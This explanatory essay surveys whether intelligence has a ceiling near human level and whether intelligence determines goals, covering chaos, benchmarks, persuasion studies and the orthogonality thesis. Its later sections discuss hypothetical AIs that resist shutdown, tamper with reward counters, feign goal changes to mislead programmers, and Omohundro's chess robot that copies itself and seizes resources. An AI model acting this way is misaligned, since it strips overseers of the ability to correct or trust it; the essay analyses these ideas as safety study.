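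Researchers may now have proof of a related limit. The permanent is a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, and for a 13 by 13 grid the written-out formula has more than six billion terms. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient series of additions and multiplications can compute it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of this on 23 November 2026, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Automated checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company's warning that no human mathematician had checked it. If either proof is correct, no reasoner, however intelligent, can find an efficient arithmetic method for computing the permanent.

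### Prediction and chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose they double every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems. Making the measurements ten times as accurate then delays a given error by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about a week. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. Forecasts may therefore be limited to a few weeks, however accurate the measurements are.

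A superintelligence would therefore still be poor at long-range weather forecasting. But reaching a goal doesn't always require a long forecast. A pilot can fly through unpredictable turbulence by correcting the aircraft as it moves, and faster corrections would help even if better predictions were impossible.

People already do some tasks as well as they can be done. At noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player can only draw against a careful child. Intelligence as a whole would peak near human level only if most tasks that matter were like this, and the results on hardness and chaos don't come close to showing that they are. Those results mean that a much better reasoner may do only slightly better on certain tasks, although a slight advantage can be enough to win a competition.

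### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch argues for human parity on different grounds. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people have crossed a similar threshold as "universal explainers", because they can make guesses about anything, then criticise and improve them. They can also extend their memories with writing and their speed with computers. If so, people could in principle understand any explanation another mind could have, and machines could differ from people only in speed and memory.

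The philosopher Colin McGinn argued the opposite in 1989. A rat cannot grasp what an electron is, and McGinn saw no reason to think that human minds, which also evolved, can grasp everything. He called this limit cognitive closure and thought it prevents humans from understanding the link between brain and consciousness. His position is hard to test because nobody can state a truth that no human can understand. Deutsch could also reply that rats are below the threshold, so they are a poor guide to creatures above it.

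Even if Deutsch is right that, in principle, only speed and memory separate human reasoners from others, those differences can be enormous. A person who carried out one step of a program every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to complete 10¹⁵ steps. An H100 chip performs about that many operations in one second. The person could also carry out the steps without understanding the program, so being able to run any program by hand does not prove that people can understand any explanation.

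For example, in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as too much for any human to digest. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had full confidence in the proof after about a day of automated checks. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

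This case is consistent with Deutsch's view, because Lean breaks a proof into logical steps that a patient person could follow. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading it would take about 16 years. Someone may find a shorter proof that people can understand. Until then, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but cannot follow why, and a claim about what they could understand with unlimited time is of little use to them.

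### Where progress could stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that AI systems might hit as they improve their successors:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, would fail to predict some chaotic systems and could lose a game in which it started too far behind.
- Resources are finite. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
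- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best hardware physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may make far worse use of a computer than some other kind of algorithm.
- Training data may be missing for some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
- The first system in the chain may have weaknesses that stop progress before any of the other limits matter.

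Only the first two limits apply to every reasoner, and neither gives any reason to expect a ceiling near human ability. The limits on chips and neural networks apply to only one technology, though replacing it might take decades.

Training data is the most plausible source of a ceiling near human level, since a system that learned only by imitating people might well become about as good as the best of them. Developers can get past this ceiling in areas such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, by letting a system practise and rewarding it for success. Ord thinks progress may level off in areas without such checks, even with unlimited computing power. It is unclear how much of what matters falls into those areas, and a better way of judging the answers would raise the ceiling there too.

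## How far machines have passed human performance

Games have the longest record of machines reaching human level and then passing it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, used this record to estimate how long programs took to go from human beginner level to the level of the best players.

### Crossing the human range

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Time between |
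|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1952 (a respectable amateur) | 1994 | About 40 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

These dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting point from a graph whose sources the group could not find. The end point is firmer, because in 2006 the program Rybka got a higher rating than any human had ever held. The computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but a single match doesn't prove which player is stronger overall.

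Go has a similar problem. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies more on a result from that October, when a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. The newer version was probably better than Ke Jie, unless he would have won nearly nine in ten games against the May version.

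The date when AI passed humans at StarCraft depends on what counts as a fair game. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, uses December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0. Critics said AlphaStar had won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any human, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right. DeepMind later limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, it still outperformed 99.8% of players, which leaves about one in 500 who was as good or better.

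The apparent leap in three years for photographs is measured against very few people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level on five people, who got between 74% and 89% of the images right, and its expert level on one trained person with an error rate of 5.1%. A program passed the expert level in 2015 with an error rate of 4.5%. But according to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), people still outperformed such models in real-world use, even though the models did well on the test images.

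The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, so an AI that reached the first level would soon pass the second. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide compared with what lies below it, since programs took decades to cross it even in narrow skills. Most of those examples are board games, however, and general intelligence may behave differently.

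The reply is about the speed of progress and doesn't settle how far ability can extend above the human level. The important evidence on that question is how programs progressed after passing the human range. If human ability were near the limit, programs should have levelled off soon after reaching it.

### Chess ratings and the ceiling in a game

In chess they kept improving for at least another 20 years. Players measure strength with Elo ratings, which depend only on results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated A can expect the following average score against a player rated B:

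E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

In chess's Elo system, a player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with an equal rating, 0.76 with a lead of 200 points and 0.91 with a lead of 400. A beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. Magnus Carlsen is first on the official December 2026 list with 2804 and Fabiano Caruana is second with 2792, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026).

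Chess programs are rated far above Carlsen. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, the tester Rebel rates the free program Stockfish 18 at 3804, exactly 1,000 points above him. If the two ratings were comparable, Carlsen could expect to draw about one game in 160 and lose the rest. They are not strictly comparable, because programs earn their ratings by playing each other. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) rates the same program at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions.

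Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 of the chess program could play the human champion on equal terms with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the program would have about seven seconds. This is the developers' own estimate, but it is for a version that is now far out of date.

On the single list that AI Impacts used, the top chess engine rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, nearly as large as the gap between an average player and a professional. Engines have kept improving since then. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and that version 19 gained up to 44 more.

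Strong chess programs now draw most of their games against each other. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder ran a January 2026 version of Stockfish through 27,000 games against other strong programs. It won 33%, drew 62% and lost 5%. It won more than six times as often as it lost, but its score of 64% puts it only about 100 rating points above its average opponent.

Draws limit how high a chess rating can go. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. Suppose the best program drew nine games in ten against a perfect player and lost the tenth. The perfect player would average 0.55 points per game, which gives it a rating lead of only 35 points. A program that good could not raise its rating much further against the same opponents, however much more intelligent it became.

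Machines have already reached the limit of performance in checkers. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so nothing can beat a program that plays perfectly. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to that limit, losing fewer than ten games in about 40 years. But people are nowhere near the limit in chess, a harder game, so their strength in checkers doesn't show that they are the most intelligent players possible.

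### Mathematics, unfamiliar games and long tasks

Language models can do a much wider range of tasks than game-playing programs, and their results have improved very quickly. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model at the time solved about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate the best models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

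There is no proper human score for comparison. In 2025, Epoch gave eight teams of students and specialists four and a half hours and internet access to work on an easier selection of FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19%. More time would have helped them, but probably no individual could solve all of Tier 4, because the problems come from many specialised fields. But mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so even a perfect score can't show that a model is better than mathematicians as a group.

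Open problems can show whether machines have passed human performance, because nobody knows the answers beforehand. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The whole profession had failed to get these results, as it had failed to get the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They don't give a success rate, because companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom say how many others the models attempted.

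ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to ordinary intelligence. It puts a player into unfamiliar computer games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% when the test launched in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

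Those later scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that relays the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which included OpenAI's tools for managing what the model remembers. The standard harness's score is the fair one for comparing models, but the higher score matters more to the question of a ceiling because it suggests that much of the remaining gap came from how the model kept track of the game, and that better software could close it.

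The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's 50% time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours.

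METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the test can't establish the upper limit of what the models can do. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a person for two working days. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it timed usually didn't already know the project. An employee who knew it would finish faster, so the same task would count as shorter and the model's horizon would be lower.

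Errors in the tests also limit what they can measure when scores are near the top. Epoch's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors hardly affected comparisons when the best models scored 5%, but when models get nearly everything right, an answer marked wrong may be correct. Checking it takes someone at least as good as the examiner.

### Research and reliability

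Models that do well on tests are not yet good independent researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have seen the answers in their training data. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

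Two papers are a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the result is consistent with how this task differs from the tests above. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, while a researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether the results support an interesting claim. Even the impressive proofs of 2026 mostly answered questions that people had chosen.

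Reliability is a more general weakness. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. In 2025 METR initially measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but at 80% reliability its horizon was about 25 minutes. Failures accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't fix its mistakes completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

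OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human help. People make mistakes too, but they are usually better at noticing that a long project has gone wrong. This is a serious practical limit on current systems, but it gives no reason to expect a ceiling, since the horizons at both levels of reliability have grown quickly.

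A machine that is superhuman against normal opponents can also have a serious weakness that a person can learn to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Ordinary amateurs could beat this program, but it won over 97% of its games against KataGo. A strong amateur then learned its method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

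A machine can outperform people at many separate tasks without being better than them in general. An assistant that beats the best specialists at mathematics, programming and chess may still misunderstand a job and need someone to notice. But the skills where models are strongest, such as programming, are among the most useful for acting in the world.

### Tasks with little room above experts

Some people argue that the most important tasks leave little room above expert level. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that machines can far exceed people at chess. They think other tasks are different because some of the error comes from the unpredictability of the world, so more intelligence can't remove it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading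 people to act against their own interests.

A coin toss shows how forecasting accuracy can have a ceiling. A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The best forecast for a fair coin is 50%, which always scores 0.25, and even a superintelligence couldn't do better on average without information about the toss. If geopolitics were mostly like this, the best forecasters might already be close to the limit.

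Forecasting tournaments have so far been consistent with the prediction, although the evidence is getting old. In October 2025, a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The best model scored 0.101, and lower scores are better. Both predicted events whose outcomes nobody yet knew, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

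Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to get about as good as trained people, so a large machine lead would refute them, but catching up would not. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, so a gap of 0.02 could be most of the remaining room for improvement or a small part of it. Groups of forecasters usually beat their individual members, which suggests that at least the typical expert is not at the limit.

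The evidence on persuasion counts much more strongly against the objection. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraising canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A lead that large would be impossible if experts were already close to the limit set by unpredictable listeners.

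The study doesn't quite test the original prediction, because people who give to charity may be glad they did, and convincing someone to do something they will regret could be harder. The paper is a preprint, so other researchers may still find problems with it. But the study undermines the broader idea that years of training and practice bring people close to the best possible performance whenever a task involves other people.

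Irreducible uncertainty is best understood as a limit on particular tasks, like draws in checkers. It can keep a superintelligence from predicting an election better than an expert, as chaos makes its long-range weather forecasts poor, but it doesn't limit what the same system can do in chemistry or programming. Even a system that only matched the accuracy of the best forecasters could make thousands of forecasts in the time they need for one.

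### Learning from people and going beyond them

An imitator can become better than the people it copies, which weakens the argument that systems trained on human data will level off near human ability. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position, while the other 60% are split among several different mistakes. A program that always plays the most common move will play the best one. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and it played at about 1500. But when most people make the same mistake, the program copies it, and a similar model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such improvement.

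Predicting what people write can also be harder than writing it. A scientist reporting an experiment has already seen the result, but a model predicting the next words of the report must work it out. Better understanding could therefore keep improving a model's predictions even after the model had matched the writers, though nobody knows how far this goes in practice.

Through self-play, a program can learn without human examples. One Go program, trained without any human games, started with random moves, played against itself and learned from which side won. It then won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. The version it defeated had begun by studying human games.

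Go suits this method unusually well because its rules allow unlimited practice and always identify the winner. AlphaStar, which plays a more complicated game, first learned from replays of human matches and then improved by playing copies of itself. Developers now train language models in a similar order, first on human text and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success.

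An early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained on text and rewarded it for correct answers, without showing it worked solutions at that stage. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Researchers dispute how much of such a gain is new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that training had mainly taught the models to pick good approaches they could already produce. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a system more reliable but does not take it far beyond what it learned from people.

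The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strict version of that view. A model could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from human writing, because nobody had written one. It may have combined existing ideas, but human mathematicians do that too, and they had not found a proof in more than 160 years. Even if training only makes rare successes more common, a success that would otherwise take a billion attempts is out of reach in practice until training makes it likely.

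Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of human data may be a fairly small obstacle, since systems can generate new data by acting in simulations and in the real world. This requires some way to tell success from failure, but not necessarily a mathematical proof. In persuasion, for example, a developer can measure whether listeners change their minds and reward the system when they do. The imitation argument is strongest where feedback is slow or ambiguous, as in running a government or choosing a research programme that will pay off in 20 years. Practice in these areas takes a lot of time and resources for machines too, so they may have to rely on human judgement for much longer.

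## Whether intelligence determines goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, great intelligence doesn't have to come with good aims, which is one reason to worry about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, compares intelligence and final goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph on which almost every point is a possible agent. He writes that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". A superintelligence might care only about calculating digits of pi, making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island.

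"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal, which is narrower than what many philosophers call rationality. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about future pain if it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by booking all his painful operations for Tuesdays.

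The idea goes back to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A person can work out by reasoning that a glass contains poison, but whether they drink it depends on whether they want to live. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter apply this to machines, saying that an AGI would use its intelligence to achieve its goals and would not conclude that they were pointless.

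Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume was mistaken and some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is wrong, can motivate an agent without desire. The agent might have desires strong enough to outweigh those beliefs. An agent might also be very intelligent without ever forming them, or work so differently from a human that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

### Possible goals and likely goals

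*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes two forms of the thesis. In the weak form, for more or less any combination of intelligence level and final goal, there is some environment in which an agent could have that combination. In the strong form, more or less any combination is possible in every environment, whatever other agents are present.

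Neither form implies that all goals are equally likely. A keyboard can produce any string of letters, but most of what people type is words. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for worrying about AI exaggerates the danger by switching between the modest claim that hostile goals are possible and a stronger one.

The complaint is partly fair to Bostrom. He says in a footnote that the thesis is only about what is logically possible, but he also writes that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. This claim about which goals are likely needs its own argument. The claim was more convincing when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand, since a program that calculates pi is short and nobody can write one that defines human welfare. Developers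 now start by training a model on an enormous amount of human writing, and it is far from obvious that they could give such a model only one simple goal.

### Armstrong's arguments for the thesis

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

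Armstrong starts with AIXI, an ideal but uncomputable agent that pursues whatever reward signal it receives. He then imagines a being with similar powers that wants paperclips and tries to design a paperclip-maximising machine that could exist in our universe. If the designer could succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the designer itself is not. People who reject the thesis have to say that the designer would fail, and that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive would fail too.

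One weakness is that AIXI pursues its reward signal, which isn't quite the same as pursuing paperclips. If tampering with the paperclip counter were easier than making paperclips, such an agent would tamper with the counter. AIXI therefore shows that an agent can pursue any signal, but less clearly that it can pursue any goal in the outside world.

Armstrong's argument from oracles avoids this problem. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. That AI would query the oracle about the consequences of each option and pick the best one for its goal, so the two together would be a superintelligence with that goal. This is probably his best argument, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of actions, and there is no obvious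 reason why its predictions would be useful for only one purpose.

For human-level AI, he points to the variety of human goals, from those of saints to those of serial killers and conceptual artists. People also work hard at things they don't care about because someone pays them. A designer could combine employer and employee in a single system, which would pursue whatever the employer part could measure.

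Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that all superintelligent systems would end up with the same few goals. The people building an AI would try to stop it from changing the goals they gave it. Someone who wanted an immoral machine would take every precaution against its becoming moral, and all those precautions would have to fail for the machine to become moral anyway. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Chess programs passed the best humans long ago and still only play chess, though such narrow programs are weak evidence about general ones.

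Armstrong admits that his arguments don't prove the thesis for systems people could build, which may be unable to have some kinds of goals. For those systems, he concludes only that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

Many people think a mind far better than ours would work out what is right and do that, rather than spend its existence making paperclips. The philosopher Alan Gewirth made a careful argument of this kind in 1978. He argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so it must claim a right to them, and consistency then requires it to grant the same right to all other agents. The step from needing something to having a right to it is doubtful. A chess player knows that her opponent needs his queen as much as she needs hers, but she still takes it if she can.

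Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, shows that the moral objection requires three premises to be true together:

- There are objective moral facts.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any such agent that knows them must act on them.

Many philosophers accept the first premise, that moral facts exist. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view, called moral realism, and 28% leaned the other way. The two sides cannot settle the question by experiment. Realists say people know that torturing a child for fun is wrong as surely as they know anything. Their opponents reply that evolution and upbringing can explain why people believe this, whether or not there is a moral fact behind it.

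If moral facts exist, the second premise is fairly plausible, because a system that outperforms people in nearly every field would probably outperform them in moral philosophy too. But moral facts might leave no evidence. People who agree on every medical fact about abortion still disagree about whether it is wrong, so intelligence may not help much without the right starting assumptions. Bostrom adds that an agent could be excellent at planning but lack some other ability it needs to understand morality.

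The third premise is the weakest. Only 35% of respondents to the same survey were internalists, philosophers who believe that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily linked. The objection requires a moral motivation that always outweighs other desires, but most internalists claim only that judging an act wrong gives a person some motivation to avoid it. Other desires can outweigh that motivation, as they do whenever people do something they believe is wrong.

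Some internalists would say that an agent unmoved by morality hasn't understood it. Such an agent could still know exactly which acts people call wrong and why, and be just as dangerous. Häggström imagines an AI that cares only about winning at Go. It might agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments but see no reason to care.

Someone who thinks the first premise has a 60% chance of being true, and that each later premise has a 60% chance if the ones before it are true, should put the chance that all three are true at about 22%. If all three are true, even the weak form of the thesis fails for sufficiently intelligent agents, because they could not keep an immoral goal in any environment.

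People might not be safe even from a superintelligence that had to do the right thing. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. The superintelligence would then turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best arrangement, so everyone would probably die. He suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to maximize pleasure. But people could impose this compromise only on an AI that moral facts did not compel to do the right thing.

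### Müller and Cannon on two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize how others use the orthogonality thesis. They say the usual argument for existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival) has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

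They think each premise uses "intelligence" in a different sense. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can do, including thinking about ethics and which goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one already has. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

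Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligence that wants to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily imagine it realising that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that killing people is bad or that it should keep its promises. It seems arbitrary to assume that it would reason about everything except ethics.

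Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought doesn't mean accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese without believing it. Whether it accepts that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means worse for winning at Go, the statement may be false. If it means forbidden by some moral code, the AI can accept the statement and carry on as before. The thought would change its behaviour only if moral facts could compel it to act, so the argument again depends on the three premises.

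He also explains why reflection might leave the AI's goal unchanged. To compare two goals, an agent needs a standard, and the only one it has is its current goal. If a paperclip maximiser considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to.

This answers the charge that the argument is invalid. Instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because an agent that is good enough at achieving its goals could escape control regardless of its other abilities. It could also be excellent at ethical reasoning without acting ethically, just as an anthropologist can work out what a religion forbids without following its rules.

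But the reply assumes that the agent has a definite final goal to use as its standard. Häggström doubts that people have one, and he admits that his defence of stable goals is partly circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that an AI that changed its mind in this way would never really have been a paperclip maximiser.

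Human goals are vague and often conflict, and thinking about them can change them. A trained AI may be similar, in which case Müller and Cannon are right to expect that reflection could change its goals. That is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would have one fixed goal, but it doesn't refute the weak form of the thesis. The new goals also might not be better.

### Agents that gain by changing their goals

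Even an agent with a definite goal sometimes has a reason to give it up. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying produces more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its own goal.

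Miller and colleagues give an example closer to the problem of controlling AI, in which a paperclip maximiser expects its programmers to turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it would gain by breaking the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes the change easy for them to see.

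For example, suppose the AI has a 10% chance of surviving with its original goal, and would make 100 billion paperclips if it survived. With the new goal, it has a 90% chance of surviving but would make only 50 billion. Changing its goal raises the expected number of paperclips from 10 billion to 45 billion, so the change is worth making by its original standard.

An agent usually has this kind of reason only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals. Miller and colleagues think that if many equally capable AIs had to compete fiercely to survive, they might abandon almost all their original goals and end up with goals nearly identical to one another's.

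These cases are counterexamples to the strong form of the thesis, because in some environments an intelligent agent won't keep certain goals. As Miller and colleagues say, they don't affect the weak form. They also give little reassurance that humans could control an AI. An AI would serve its original goal even better by only pretending to change, so people would need a reliable way to inspect what it wants. And a superintelligence much more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals to please others.

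### Values learned together with knowledge

Heylighen argues that real intelligence can't be separated from values, because no agent could check every possible outcome. Even a chess game can go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. Animals cope by noticing only what matters to them, such as food, danger and each other. Evolution shaped their knowledge and values together, and the values keep thinking manageable by filtering out the rest.

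Heylighen thinks an agent with one rigid goal and no such filter would be overwhelmed by possibilities. If this is true of every possible agent, a general intelligence devoted only to paperclips can't exist, and even the weak form of the thesis is false for goals like that. Chess is a difficult case for this view. The best programs ignore most possible moves because they have good estimates of what helps them win, and they play far better than any human without having any other goal. Heylighen could reply that chess is a tiny environment and that a single-minded agent would fail in a larger one. But such an agent might need only a better sense of what is relevant to its goal, and he doesn't show that this has to include concern for people.

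Heylighen's argument about language models is more convincing. These models learn facts and values from the same human writing. If someone asked a model to plan a paperclip factory, he says, it would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible plan. This is evidence about which goals are likely in systems built by one method, and it doesn't contradict either form of the thesis.

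Even in language models, knowledge and values are only loosely linked. Human writing describes fraud, cruelty and war, so a model trained on it also learns a lot about how people do those things. Training on human writing probably makes humanlike values more likely, but later training can change them. Developers train models further by rewarding success at tasks, and researchers have changed a model's values with a little extra training while leaving most of its abilities intact.

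### What follows for control

The weak form of the thesis is very likely true, and it is enough to rule out relying on intelligence alone to make an AI good. As Everitt and colleagues put it, beneficial goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. But the thesis doesn't imply that a superintelligence will have bad goals, and Bostrom accepts that people might deliberately build one that values human welfare. Predicting harm also requires evidence about the goals that training produces, or an argument that even harmless final goals give an agent reason to seek power.

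The thesis is also partly good news for control. If intelligence determined an agent's goals, developers could not choose them. Armstrong points out that people who reject the thesis must believe that no method could keep a superintelligence to a goal that people had chosen. Its behaviour might still be good, but people would not control it.

Häggström describes an intermediate possibility that Armstrong suggested to him. A superintelligence's goals might change as it reflects, then settle at one of a limited number of end points, like a ball rolling into one of several valleys. Developers could not freely choose the end point, but they could influence it through the goals they gave the system at the start. They would have to work out which end points are safe for people before the system begins to change its goals.

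## Whether most goals give a reason to seek power

An AI with a harmless final goal could still do a lot of harm while pursuing it. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. He writes that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It needn't dislike people or enjoy power to do this, because it can't win games while it is off and will win more with more computing power.

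### Survival, stable goals and resources

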